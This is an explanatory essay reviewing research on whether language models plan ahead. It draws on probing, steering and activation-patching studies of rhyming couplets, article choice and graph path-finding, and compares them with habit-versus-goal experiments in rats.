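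Whether a model learns to plan also depends on how many tokens it is trained to predict at once. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used graphs with two paths of five points. Models with ordinary training stayed at 50% accuracy however many examples they were given. Models that also had to predict one token further ahead during training reached 100% with half a million examples, although they still wrote their answers one token at a time. The researchers then tried a tree that branches at every point, where following the last link no longer works. Models with ordinary training began to learn this task as the data or the model grew, but those trained to predict further ahead still did better in most cases.

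Huang and colleagues also tested logic puzzles in which the model must find a combination of true and false values that satisfies every condition. Accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens at a time. On a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

In a simplified two-layer transformer, the extra prediction taught the first layer to attend to the goal and the second to use the goal to find the point before it. This network therefore has a plan in the same sense that Leela's does. Its weights contain the procedure, while the goal and the route come from the prompt.

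Learning to predict a few tokens further ahead isn't always enough to solve a planning task. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models that predicted four tokens at once failed on a graph with five paths of length five. The only model to solve it had also learned to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear.

Ordinary next-token training succeeds when the graph is stored in the model's weights instead of given in the prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on one large path-star graph. The transformer learned each link separately, along with the full routes to some endpoints. It could then write routes to other endpoints, though it had never seen those routes whole.

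The researchers attribute this to how the network stored the links. It represented each point as a list of numbers, with more similar lists for points closer together on the graph. They call this *geometric memory*, in contrast to associative memory, which would be a table of neighbouring pairs. Geometric memory makes it easy to tell which arm leads to an endpoint. The model arguably did much of the planning during training, because the stored arrangement reflects every route. But no training example contained the new routes, so the model had not simply copied them from its training data.

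### Rewarding whole answers

Developers usually follow next-token training with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes complete answers and receives a reward R for each. A basic method changes the weights in this direction, averaged over many answers:

R · Σₜ ∇ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

In reinforcement learning, the reward for the whole answer multiplies every token's term in the training update, so a good ending makes the opening words more likely too. Next-token training can improve what the model computes at an early word, but the training text fixes which word appears there, whereas reinforcement learning also changes which word the model chooses.

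Suppose people begin a certain kind of proof with method A 70% of the time and method B 30% of the time. The model finishes the proof correctly 20% of the time after starting with A and 60% of the time after starting with B. Next-token training teaches it to choose A 70% of the time. If each correct proof gets a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32. Starting with B gets 0.28 more than this on average and starting with A gets 0.12 less, so reinforcement learning shifts the model towards B because starting with B more often leads to a correct proof.

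The model might make this change by working out where each method would lead, or it might just learn to start with B out of habit. Reward can produce the first kind of mechanism, as the Sokoban networks show, at least in recurrent networks playing a game. Evidence from language models is less direct. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-120B partly by reinforcement learning, but the model's choices in the four-in-a-row tournament were still myopic. A better test would compare how one model represents later words before and after reinforcement learning.

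Reinforcement learning would not necessarily solve the path-star task either. A model that follows whichever arm it enters will reach the goal only if its first number is right. The reward therefore indicates whether that number was correct, which ordinary training already did, but does not help the model learn the backward steps. Reinforcement learning would probably help more if the model could write notes before answering, since it could then use them to trace the path back from the goal.

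### The objective and the mechanism

Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that calling a model "just a next-token predictor" confuses the task that shaped it with how it works. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person solving a maths problem isn't thinking about either. Alexander draws a closer comparison with predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. If the theory is right, prediction also shaped much of human thought, yet people doing arithmetic carry digits without thinking about what they will hear next.

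Alexander's example from AI is how Claude predicts line breaks. To predict when a line will end, the model has to track how many characters the line already contains. Anthropic's researchers found that it represents this count as a position on a twisted curve in six dimensions, and that it compares quantities by an operation like rotating the curves. The task was pure next-token prediction, but the model did not perform it by using a table of which tokens tend to precede a line break.

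This shows that training a model to predict the next token doesn't mean it contains only statistics about the next token. It doesn't show that any particular model plans. An objective can allow many mechanisms and still make some of them much easier to learn. Bachmann and Nagarajan had reported an example two years earlier, in which models trained on the path-star task learned to copy links even though a planning method would have satisfied the training objective perfectly.

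Rofin and colleagues found both effects in a transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game played with discs on a grid of 64 squares. At any point in a game, the contents of some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. The network represented these squares too, but less accurately than the ones that mattered immediately. The researchers traced the difference to the loss on the next move, which strengthened only the representations of the immediately useful squares. Representations of the others improved partly through pre-caching and partly because the network uses the same weights at every position, so something it learns for one point in a game also appears at others.

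### Tasks that first appear in the prompt

In-context learning, in which the prompt specifies a new task, provides the clearest cases of a model working out something that training did not store. A prompt might give two examples of an invented rule, "red 4 blue" becoming "blue 4 red" and "cat 7 dog" becoming "dog 7 cat", and then ask about "oak 2 elm". To begin its answer with "elm", the model has to work out from the examples, without any change to its weights, that the outer words swap places.

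One mechanism behind this ability is the *induction head*, which finds where the current token appeared earlier and copies what followed it. If a story has already mentioned "Captain Vorlund", the next "Captain" will make "Vorlund" more likely, even if the name appeared nowhere in the training text. This takes two layers of attention. The first records, at "Vorlund", that the previous word was "Captain", and the second uses that record to find "Vorlund" when "Captain" appears again.

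The record is often useless for predicting the word right after "Vorlund", so it is a small example of pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues tested a similar mechanism with sequences that began with random tokens and continued with whichever tokens had most often followed "A". Ordinary two-layer transformers learned the task, but myopic ones couldn't. So at least some of the mechanisms for learning new tasks from a prompt depend on training signals that reach back from later tokens.

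The path-star task is also a test of in-context learning, because each prompt contains a new graph. Bachmann and Nagarajan chose the points' labels from 100 numbers. With two arms and nine points, this allows 100 × 99 × … × 92, or about 6.9 × 10¹⁷, combinations of graph and goal. The training set had only 200,000 examples, and no model could have stored the answers to more than a tiny fraction of the combinations, so a model that solves new graphs reliably must have learned a way to find the path. Training still fixed the function from prompts to probabilities, but it can't have fixed the content of the plan, because the start, goal and links first appear in the prompt.

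Models don't always make good use of what they pick up in this way. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested them on invented networks of words, whose links determine which word can follow which, using 1,000 different assignments of words to each network. Earlier work had found that a model's activations come to reflect the layout of such a network as it reads examples. In one version of the test, the model had to continue the sequence immediately. In the other, it was told to give the next word in a separate reply, so it had to carry the information across the tokens that mark where a reply begins. The paper concludes that a model can represent the network without being able to predict the next word reliably from it.

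## What would tell a learned plan from a stored regularity?

The words a model writes rarely reveal whether it planned them. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At least three mechanisms could produce that second line.

The model might *recall* the couplet. If the two lines appeared together in its training text, its weights could store them as a fixed sequence, as they seem to store the story of Jack and the beanstalk. It might instead *improvise*, writing "His hunger was like a starving" because those words suit a line about grabbing a carrot, and looking for a rhyme only at the last word. Or it might *plan*, choosing "rabbit" at the end of the first line and then writing those same words because they lead up to "rabbit".

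*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses this couplet to contrast improvisation with planning. Recall is the clearest case of a stored regularity, but improvisation can also rely on stored regularities, such as which words tend to follow "starving". Recall, improvisation and planning can all produce the same text, but they lead to different predictions about what a researcher will find by examining the model's activations, or by changing them or the prompt.

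| Test | If the model recalls | If it improvises | If it plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read "rabbit" from the activations at the end of the first line | Probably works | May work, because the first line makes "rabbit" likely | Works |
| Remove "rabbit" at that point | The stored line continues, or recall breaks down | The line stays the same | The ending and the middle words both change |
| Replace "rabbit" with "green" at that point | The stored line continues, or recall breaks down | The line stays the same | The line ends in "green", and the middle words suit it |
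| Change the first line so that it needs another rhyme | The stored line continues, or recall breaks down | The ending changes, but the middle words don't prepare for it | The ending changes, and the middle words prepare for it |
| Require a rhyme word that never appeared in training | Fails | The model can add the word at the end, but the line may not suit it | The line can lead up to the word |

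Reading "rabbit" from the activations is the weakest of these tests, because it can succeed under all three mechanisms.

### How the tests work

Researchers train a probe to predict a later word from the activations at the end of many first lines, then test it on new ones. As with the probe of Leela's network, success shows that the activations contain information about the word, but not that the model uses it.

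Researchers can suppress a word by finding a feature for it, subtracting that feature from the activations at the end of the first line, and letting the model write the next line. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed "rabbit" this way, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line as well as the rhyming word. The position of the edit matters because suppressing "rabbit" just before the last word could also change the ending of an improvised line, but suppressing it a whole line earlier shouldn't.

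Removing a feature can make its role look larger or smaller than it is. A strong edit may disrupt the model's writing in general, so researchers also suppress random features for comparison. If an edit has no effect, the model may still have the same information at another position. Replacing "rabbit" with an unrelated word such as "green" gives clearer evidence than removing it, because general damage is unlikely to produce a sensible line that ends in "green".

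Even then, the model might write much the same line and attach "green" to the end. *What's the plan?* tests whether the middle words prepare for the ending by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model supply that word. For example, "And stood for years, enduring every" originally ended in "trick". The remaining text doesn't require a rhyme, so if the model still supplies words that rhyme with "trick" more often than chance, something in the middle words must favour them.

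The subject of the first line could also cause this result. A line about a carrot makes both hunger and rabbits more likely, even if the model improvises. The test is more convincing when the first line stays the same and steering alone changes the rhyme, as long as the steering doesn't also change the subject.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a different check. Hanna and Ameisen take the middle words from an ordinary run and from a run steered towards a new rhyme. They then have the model complete both, steering it towards the new rhyme each time. If the words from the steered run set up that rhyme, the model should reach it more often after them than after the words from the ordinary run.

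Researchers can change the goal in the prompt without access to the activations, but this also changes the model's input, so a model with enough stored responses could pass the test. Unfamiliar material makes this explanation less likely. For example, a prompt could introduce an invented animal called a "brabbit" and ask for a couplet about one. No stored couplet would end in that word, but a model might still reach it without planning ahead, so researchers would also have to check whether the middle words prepare for it.

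### Habits and goals in rats

Psychologists faced a similar problem with rats. A rat may press a lever because it expects food or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the press, and the behaviour looks the same either way. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then paired the pellets with a drug that made the rats ill, a procedure called *outcome devaluation*. A rat that presses to get the pellets should now press less, while a rat that presses from habit should keep pressing as before.

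Experimenters normally give no food during the test, because a rat that received the pellets could learn from them that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. They also have to rule out a general loss of appetite. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, researchers let mice fill up before each of two tests, once on the flavour they had worked for and once on a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on the other.

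Drummond and Niv (2024) connect the two predictions with older theories. Edward Tolman held that animals learn what their actions lead to, while Edward Thorndike held that they learn to respond to a stimulus. On Tolman's theory, an animal should also stop pressing if the lever no longer produces food, even if it still wants the food.

Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), describe the difference as two kinds of computation. A goal-directed system works through a tree of consequences. When a rat presses a lever, a pellet is delivered, going to the food tray obtains it, and the pellet is worth 1, so pressing is worth 1. If the pellet's value falls to 0, the system calculates that pressing is worth 0 too. A habit system stores only the value 1 for pressing, with no record of which food it came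 from. That value doesn't change until the rat presses again and experiences the result.

In the experiments that Daw and colleagues review, moderately trained rats pressed a lever less after its food reward was devalued, but extensively trained rats did not. Rats that had learned two actions for two different foods still responded to devaluation after extensive training. Damage to one part of the prefrontal cortex made even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation, while damage to the dorsolateral striatum kept extensively trained rats sensitive to it. The same lever press can therefore come from either of two mechanisms, and practice can shift control from one to the other.

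Replacing "rabbit" with "green" in a model's activations resembles devaluation. The prompt stays the same, as the lever does, and the researcher checks whether the earlier steps change to suit the new outcome. Frozen weights prevent the model from learning during the test, as withholding the food does for the rats. The rats also show that goal-directed behaviour can depend on learning, since a rat has to learn that the lever produces pellets before it can press it to get them.

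The comparison is less helpful in other respects. Illness changes what a rat wants, whereas a researcher who edits activations may put a model into a state that no text would produce. Experimenters can check that devaluation worked by offering the rat pellets, but it is harder to confirm that an edit removed every trace of "rabbit". Daw and colleagues explain sensitivity to devaluation by a search through a tree, but a network trained on many goals might respond correctly to a new one without searching, so a model that passes the test may still not be planning in cgdl's sense.

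### Reading later words from activations

Research on reading distant words from a language model began with *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which studied how much upcoming text the activations at a single position reveal. It used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and the study examined whether the activations at "in" contain information about "York" as well as "New".

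They tried four methods. Two used linear maps, one to predict the later token directly and the other to predict the activations that would produce it. The remaining two copied the activations at "in" into the last position of an unrelated prompt and let the model continue. One of these used ordinary prompts, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and the other used ten artificial tokens that they had trained to bring out the information.

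On 1,000 test tokens, the trained prompt identified the token after the next one in about 48% of cases. A baseline that used only common token pairs was right 20.1% of the time. The trained prompt did best with activations from the middle layers, while information about the next token was clearest in the last layer. Its accuracy rose with the model's confidence in its next token, from 26% when that confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was at least 90%.

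The copied activations account for only part of the 48%, because the method also supplied the correct next token. For example, it already had "New" when it had to predict "York". The linear maps used only the activations, and at the layer where the trained prompt did best, they were right less than 30% of the time for every type of token. The test also left out every position where the model had predicted the next token wrongly, which probably made the task easier.

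Pal and colleagues don't describe their results as planning, and link them to earlier research on how models memorise phrases. A model that has stored "New York City" as a phrase can have information about "York" before it writes "New" without planning to write "York". But stored names can't explain all of the results, since the method was no more accurate on names than on other text.

Hanna and Ameisen give an example of why such results don't establish planning. Suppose a model prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When it reaches 4, a probe that can read the current number can also predict that 14 will come five numbers later, since 4 + 5 × 2 = 14. The probe would succeed even if the model only added 2 each time, without representing 14 as a goal or using it to choose 6, 8, 10 and 12.

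### Predicting whole responses

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tried to predict properties of entire responses and drew a stronger conclusion. They trained small neural networks, called probes, on a model's activations at the end of a prompt, before it had written anything. The probes predicted how long the response would be, how many steps a mathematical solution would take, which animal would appear in a story and which multiple-choice answer the model would give after explaining its reasoning. They also predicted whether the model would answer a difficult question correctly and whether it would correctly judge a factual statement as true or false.

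The main tests used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights and their base versions. The probes did better than chance in all six tasks. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the rank correlation between predicted and actual response length was 0.85, where 1 would mean that the probe put every response in the right order. The correlation fell to 0.64 on a different collection of prompts. When asked to estimate the length of their own responses, the models did much worse than the probes.

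Dong and colleagues say a model shows response planning whenever a probe can predict a property of its upcoming response with better than trivial accuracy. This definition is too broad, because the prompt itself often allows the same prediction. A request for an essay will usually produce a longer response than a request for a capital city, and a hard mathematics problem usually takes more steps than an easy one. The problem is especially clear when the probe predicts correctness. A model that gets a medical question wrong probably didn't plan to, and a probe could predict the error by detecting signs that the question is difficult.

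The published paper discusses a related problem. If a prompt asks for a yes-or-no answer in either French or English, a probe can tell "oui" or "non" from "yes" or "no" just by detecting the language. To prevent such shortcuts, the researchers required that the first token not reveal the property, and had models explain their reasoning before choosing an answer. This stops the probe from succeeding merely by predicting the next token, but it could still use the subject or difficulty of the prompt. The researchers leave it to future work to test whether the information the probe detects affects the response.

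Hanna and Ameisen did such an experiment for the animal task. They gave models the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories and asked them to add a sentence introducing a new animal. They kept the stories in which the model added one of its four most common animals, usually at least 600 stories, and trained probes to predict the animal from the activations at the end of each prompt. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Dong and colleagues had also studied, the probes achieved similar results, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer. A perfect F1 score is 1, and random guessing among four equally common animals would give about 0.25.

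They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. While the model responded to the first prompt, they replaced its activations at the last position in every layer with those from the second. If the model used the information there to choose the animal, it should have switched to the second prompt's animal. In every model they tested, this happened less than 10% of the time, and fewer than 30% of responses changed animal at all.

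This is good evidence that a probe can find information that has little effect on what the model writes. It doesn't rule out a plan elsewhere, because the model could still read the earlier words of the first prompt, and their activations might also favour an animal. The edit had more effect on Llama than on the other models. Hanna and Ameisen give another reason to doubt that these models were planning. In one response, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage, but the words before "fox" would suit a cat or a mouse equally well, whereas the earlier words in a couplet may be chosen to lead to its rhyme.

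### Planning distance and unused routes

A probe can also mislead because it is a model in its own right. It may learn a relationship that the original network never uses, and its score depends partly on how hard the property is to predict. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, therefore measured how much information different parts of a network's computation share. They trained another network to compress all the activations for a prompt into one code from a fixed list, and did the same for the activations behind each later token. They then calculated the mutual information between the two sets of codes:

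I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is how often codes a and b occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs overall. Suppose each set has two equally common codes. The mutual information is 1 bit if the first code determines the second, and 0 if all four combinations are equally common.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small transformers on two artificial tasks. The first was to continue sentences from an invented grammar, where most rules involve nearby tokens. The information that the prompt's activations shared with later steps fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens. The second was to find a route through a graph from a list of its links. Here the activations remained informative about later steps. When the route had two intermediate points, they contained more information about the second than the first. The researchers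 suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, but note that the second point may be less uncertain.

Each graph contained two correct routes and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. For the problems the model solved, the researchers compared how much information the prompt's activations shared with the correct route the model didn't use and with the decoy. A ratio above 1 means the activations shared more information with the unused correct route.

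| Training | Route length, including both ends | Unused correct route ÷ decoy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 4 points | 7.60 | 92% |
| Next token only | 6 points | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens ahead | 4 points | 6.29 | 88% |
| Several tokens ahead | 6 points | 1.82 | 85% |

Before writing anything, these models have therefore processed the two kinds of route differently, including routes they never write down. This is closer to what cgdl wanted than the earlier probing studies were, because it involves more than one possible continuation. But a network that only marked every point connected to the goal might produce the same ratios without comparing the two correct routes.

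The method also can't show whether the model uses the shared information. The prompt determines both the early and later activations, so they can share information even if a particular part of the early activations has no influence on the later ones. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues accept that mutual information doesn't directly measure planning and use it only for comparisons within each task.

### What different researchers count as planning

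Because of these problems, recent definitions require an internal representation to affect the text. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions. In *forward planning*, a representation of a later word or concept causes the model to produce that word or concept. In *backward planning*, the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that make the later one fit.

A model can meet the first condition without the second. Given "The capital of Texas", it may represent "Austin" at "Texas" and then write "is Austin". If removing the representation stops it from writing "Austin", the model has planned forward. But it would probably have written "is" even without the representation, in which case it didn't plan backward.

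Some small Qwen3 models can work out an ending but fail to prepare for it. In one of Hanna and Ameisen's tasks, some animals leave and the model has to complete a sentence about how many remain. The small models gave the correct number whether the researchers supplied "is" or "are", even when this produced "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but they usually failed to use the result when they had to choose the verb themselves. In a similar task with articles, the best models still wrote the expected noun 30% to 40% of the time after the wrong article. The description must have made that noun likely without help from the article, but this doesn't prove that the model had represented the noun before it reached the article.

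*What's the plan?* defines forward and backward planning slightly differently. Forward planning means representing some property of a later word, and backward planning means using that representation to generate the words in between. Planning is *successful* only if the representation helps cause the later word and if the words in between make that word more likely. The property can be a sound, so a model that represents a later word's ending as "-ight" can be planning before it has selected "night" or "light".

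Nainani and colleagues look for a feature linked to one exact later token. That token must be among those the feature promotes most strongly, a condition they call *future-token encoding*. Suppressing the feature must also change the next token, change at least one token between the next token and the later one, and remove the later token from the output. They call this second condition *precursor influence*. If a feature promotes the later token but affects the text only just before that token appears, they classify it as improvisation.

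They also label a case "can't say" when the later token already appears in the prompt or when suppressing the feature produces nonsense. This leaves many cases undecided, and their method identified planning or improvisation in only 24 of 60 programming tasks.

The definitions give different results for some simple cases:

| Case | Hanna and Ameisen | *What’s the plan?* | Nainani and colleagues |
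|---|---|---|---|
| A probe can predict later numbers in 0, 2, 4, 6, but the model doesn't use that information | No planning | No successful planning | No planning |
| "Austin" causes the later "Austin" but not "is" | Forward only | Forward only | No planning |
| "Accountant" causes both "an" and "accountant" | Planning | Planning | No planning, if read literally |
| The model aims for any "-ight" rhyme and prepares for it | Planning | Planning | Planning only if a feature promotes the exact word |
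| Removing "rabbit" changes the whole line, but the original middle words hadn't prepared for "rabbit" | Forward only | Not successful | Planning |

"An accountant" fails the definition by Nainani and colleagues because there is no token between "an" and the noun for suppressing the feature to change. This looks like an accident of wording, and the difference in the last row is more important. Many edits will change the rest of a sentence, so a change doesn't show that the original was building toward a particular word. The requirement that earlier words make the later one fit better separates planning from improvisation, but it is harder to measure, because researchers must decide what counts as a good fit and an ordinary phrase may suit many endings.

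### When the dispute is about the word "plan"

A sceptic can accept all these tests and still object that the representation of the later word may be one more step in a trained pathway. Even if replacing "rabbit" with "green" changes the whole line to suit the new ending, training may have taught the model to activate "rabbit" after a line about a carrot that ends in "grab it", and to make words such as "starving" more likely when "rabbit" is active.

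When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened a feature for "night" in Qwen3 models, the models sometimes wrote "in the night". The researchers suspect that such features make phrases ending in the word more likely. If so, the feature meets their two conditions for planning, because it causes both "night" and the words that prepare for it, even though the phrase is a stored regularity.

Part of this objection is factual. A feature that works only through a few stock phrases differs greatly from a method that can prepare for almost any word, including one the prompt has just introduced. Researchers can test which of these a model has by replacing the later word with many alternatives and by trying the model on unfamiliar material. Whether the model compares "rabbit" with "habit" before choosing one is also a factual question, and it matters to anyone who thinks planning requires search.

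The fact that training produced the mechanism doesn't rule out planning. Suppose both sides agree that a model forms a representation of an ending from the prompt, that this representation causes the ending, and that the words before the ending change to suit it. Suppose they also agree on how widely the method works and whether it compares alternatives. If a sceptic still refuses to call this a plan because the model learned how to do it, the two sides disagree only about the word "plan".

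## Do language models choose an ending and write toward it?

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku came to end its couplet with "rabbit". They found that the model made an important part of the choice at the line-break token, before it had written any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise, combining the sound of "grab it" with the subject of the line only at the last word. Other researchers have since run similar experiments on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and their results differ sharply.

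### The rabbit at the line break

The Anthropic team used a *cross-layer transcoder*, a second network that uses features to approximate the model's calculations, with most features inactive at any one token. Theirs had 30 million features. From the active ones, they drew an *attribution graph*, a map of how strongly each feature raised or lowered others on a particular prompt. In the graph for "rabbit", features at the word "it" represented the sound that the next line had to match. Those features activated others for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, which later helped to produce "rabbit" at the end of the line.

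The graph describes the second network, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in Claude itself. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit", added one for "green" from a different poem, and repeated this at each token. The edit changed the last word only when they made it at the line break. This is partly expected, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only there, so there was little to suppress at other tokens. But the researchers could add "green" at any token, and adding it elsewhere didn't change the last word.

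A plan should also affect the words that lead up to the ending. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are normally active before phrases such as "like a". When the team suppressed "rabbit", the comparison disappeared and the line turned into the one about a powerful habit. They also sampled 500 complete lines from the model under each of several edits and found that the structure of the line changed to suit the new ending.

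Finally, the researchers added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Claude normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Both new lines lose the rhyme with "light" but lead naturally to their endings. Other examples are less convincing. In a poem about a bot named Claude, the model wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing earlier in the line leads to "green". In another, adding "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word. The 70% figure measures only how the lines ended, so the evidence that Claude wrote towards the new word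 comes from individual examples.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They couldn't tell whether the transcoder lacked features for the other words or Claude doesn't always plan. They got a satisfying explanation from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. The transcoder is also an imperfect copy that doesn't explain why attention goes where it does. They therefore call their examples existence proofs. The researchers made their edits in Claude itself, so the edits do show that activity at the line break can control the ending and the words before it, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary writing.

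### Planning one word ahead

Olah said, without publishing the evidence, that a feature for "astronomer" drives Claude's choice of "an". Hanna and Ameisen later ran a comparable experiment on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. One of their prompts ends "Someone who handles financial records is", which should lead to "an accountant". When "a" was correct, all five models chose it more than 80% of the time, but only the largest did as well when "an" was correct. The two smallest always chose "a", and the other two fell in between.

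The researchers looked for features connected with the coming noun at the word "is", where the model has to choose the article. They included a feature if it promoted the noun or its first few letters, or if the noun appeared in five of the ten texts that activated the feature most strongly. When a model had chosen correctly, setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. When it had chosen wrongly, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely. Multiplying random features had no such benefit.

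Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a". Since "a" is far more common in English, the models seem to write it by default and to depend on the noun mainly when "an" is correct. The amplification also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, so they have some of the same mechanisms. When these models failed to write "an", far fewer of the noun features were active than when they succeeded.

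Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the noun features promote the article directly, as they might if the model had merely learned to associate "accountant" with "an", which a sceptic such as bobsomers could argue. They amplified the noun features while holding all other features fixed, so that the noun features could act only on the output. The effect shrank, and the amplification now did harm about as often as good, so much of the influence must pass through intermediate features, including some that promote the articles themselves. In a separate test, steering with the noun features often made the models write the noun but seldom made them write "a" or "an", which also suggests that the link depends on more than a direct association.

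The model may instead treat "an accountant" as one long word. This explanation is less plausible for the prompt "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to work out that one dog remains before choosing "is" over "are". The researchers found similar planning features in that task, especially when the answer was between 1 and 3. They had less success with the Spanish articles "el" and "la". The features they found for an octopus, for example, represented the English word, which has no grammatical gender.

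These results support Olah's account of a small-scale plan, but they may not persuade someone like lsy, who objected that the question already determines the noun. A couplet is a harder test because the first line allows several endings and the model has to write most of a line before reaching one.

### Rhymes without preparation

Hanna and Ameisen had a larger Qwen3 model write 985 first lines on 43 topics, so that the models they tested wouldn't have memorised the couplets. The 14-billion-weight model completed about 60% of them with a perfect rhyme, or about 80% if matching vowels were enough. The researchers then steered each model at the end of the first line by reversing and tripling the features for the original rhyme sound and multiplying those for a different sound by seven. The two largest models wrote the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which isn't far below their normal rate,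 so the features help to determine the rhyme.

The steering also changed the middle of the line, but the new middle words didn't make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers removed the last word and continued steering, the models produced the new rhyme about as often after the original middle words as after the steered ones. Without steering, they still completed the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. By Hanna and Ameisen's definitions, the models planned forward but showed no strong sign of planning backward.

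The attribution graphs suggest why. The rhyme has little influence on how Qwen3 begins the second line. Near the end of that line, features that track position in the line cause the model to attend to the end of the first line, where the rhyme sound is represented, and bring that information forward. By then, the model has only a few words left in which to prepare for the rhyme.

In a minority of couplets, the larger models had features for a specific word that became active a little earlier. The researchers tested these features by using them to steer the models' continuations of 100 children's stories. Larger models more often produced a whole phrase that suited the word, such as "had a recurring dream". The result depended heavily on steering strength, and many continuations omitted the word, were incoherent or didn't adapt to it. At this scale, the models may be able to plan over a phrase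 but seldom over a line.

### Steering 23 models

*What’s the plan?* reaches a more positive conclusion about 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion weights. Its researchers avoided transcoders, which are expensive to train. They chose ten groups of rhyming words and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. To steer from "-ing" to "-ight", they computed

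v = 1.5 × (average activations for "-ight" lines − average activations for "-ing" lines)

at one token, using 85 lines from each group. They added v at the same token in one of the other 20 "-ing" lines and sampled 50 second lines. For each model, they used the layer and position where steering worked best.

In all but two of the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the correct one. Those two seldom rhymed anyway. Steering often changed the middle of the line too. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

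When the models had to supply the last word again without seeing the first line, all 23 produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. The researchers estimated chance from how often the models produced the other nine rhymes. Lines that the researchers had steered toward a new rhyme led the models to it about as strongly as ordinary lines led them to the original one. The researchers therefore conclude that all 23 models plan implicitly, though the smaller ones do so more weakly.

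A shared subject could explain some of this. First lines that end in "-ight" may be about the night or the stars more often than lines that end in "-ing". Averaging over 85 lines wouldn't remove this difference, so the steering could transfer the subject as well as the rhyme.

The study's other task is less open to this problem. The researchers asked questions that suggested a particular noun, such as "eye" or "heart", and steered the models at the question mark. In every model, steering from a noun that takes "an" to one that takes "a" made "an" less common in the answers and "a" more common. Because a model writes the article before the noun, this is evidence that models as small as 1 billion weights prepare for the noun. This is compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that the smallest Qwen3 models always chose "a", because shifting the proportion of articles is easier than choosing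 the right one every time.

### The last word and the line break

Steering the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. Steering at the line break, where Claude's rhyme words were active, had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used probes and activation patching to examine this difference in 14 models, the largest with 70 billion weights.

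Researchers trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word the model would write, on average about eight tokens after the line break. On ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. On couplets, probes at the line break did far better than that, and in the largest model of each family they also did clearly better than probes at the first token of the second line. This last advantage grew with model size, from 11 percentage points in Gemma-3 1B to 38 in Gemma-3 27B.

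Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used this information. They wrote five pairs of prompts with different rhymes, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the same line ending in "fear". As the model continued one prompt, they replaced its activations at one token with those from the other prompt and counted how often the second line rhymed with the other prompt instead. In one success, the model followed the "fright" line with "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". The table gives the results when they replaced activations in every layer at once, with 100 samples for each figure.

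| Model | New rhyme after replacement at the last word | New rhyme after replacement at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
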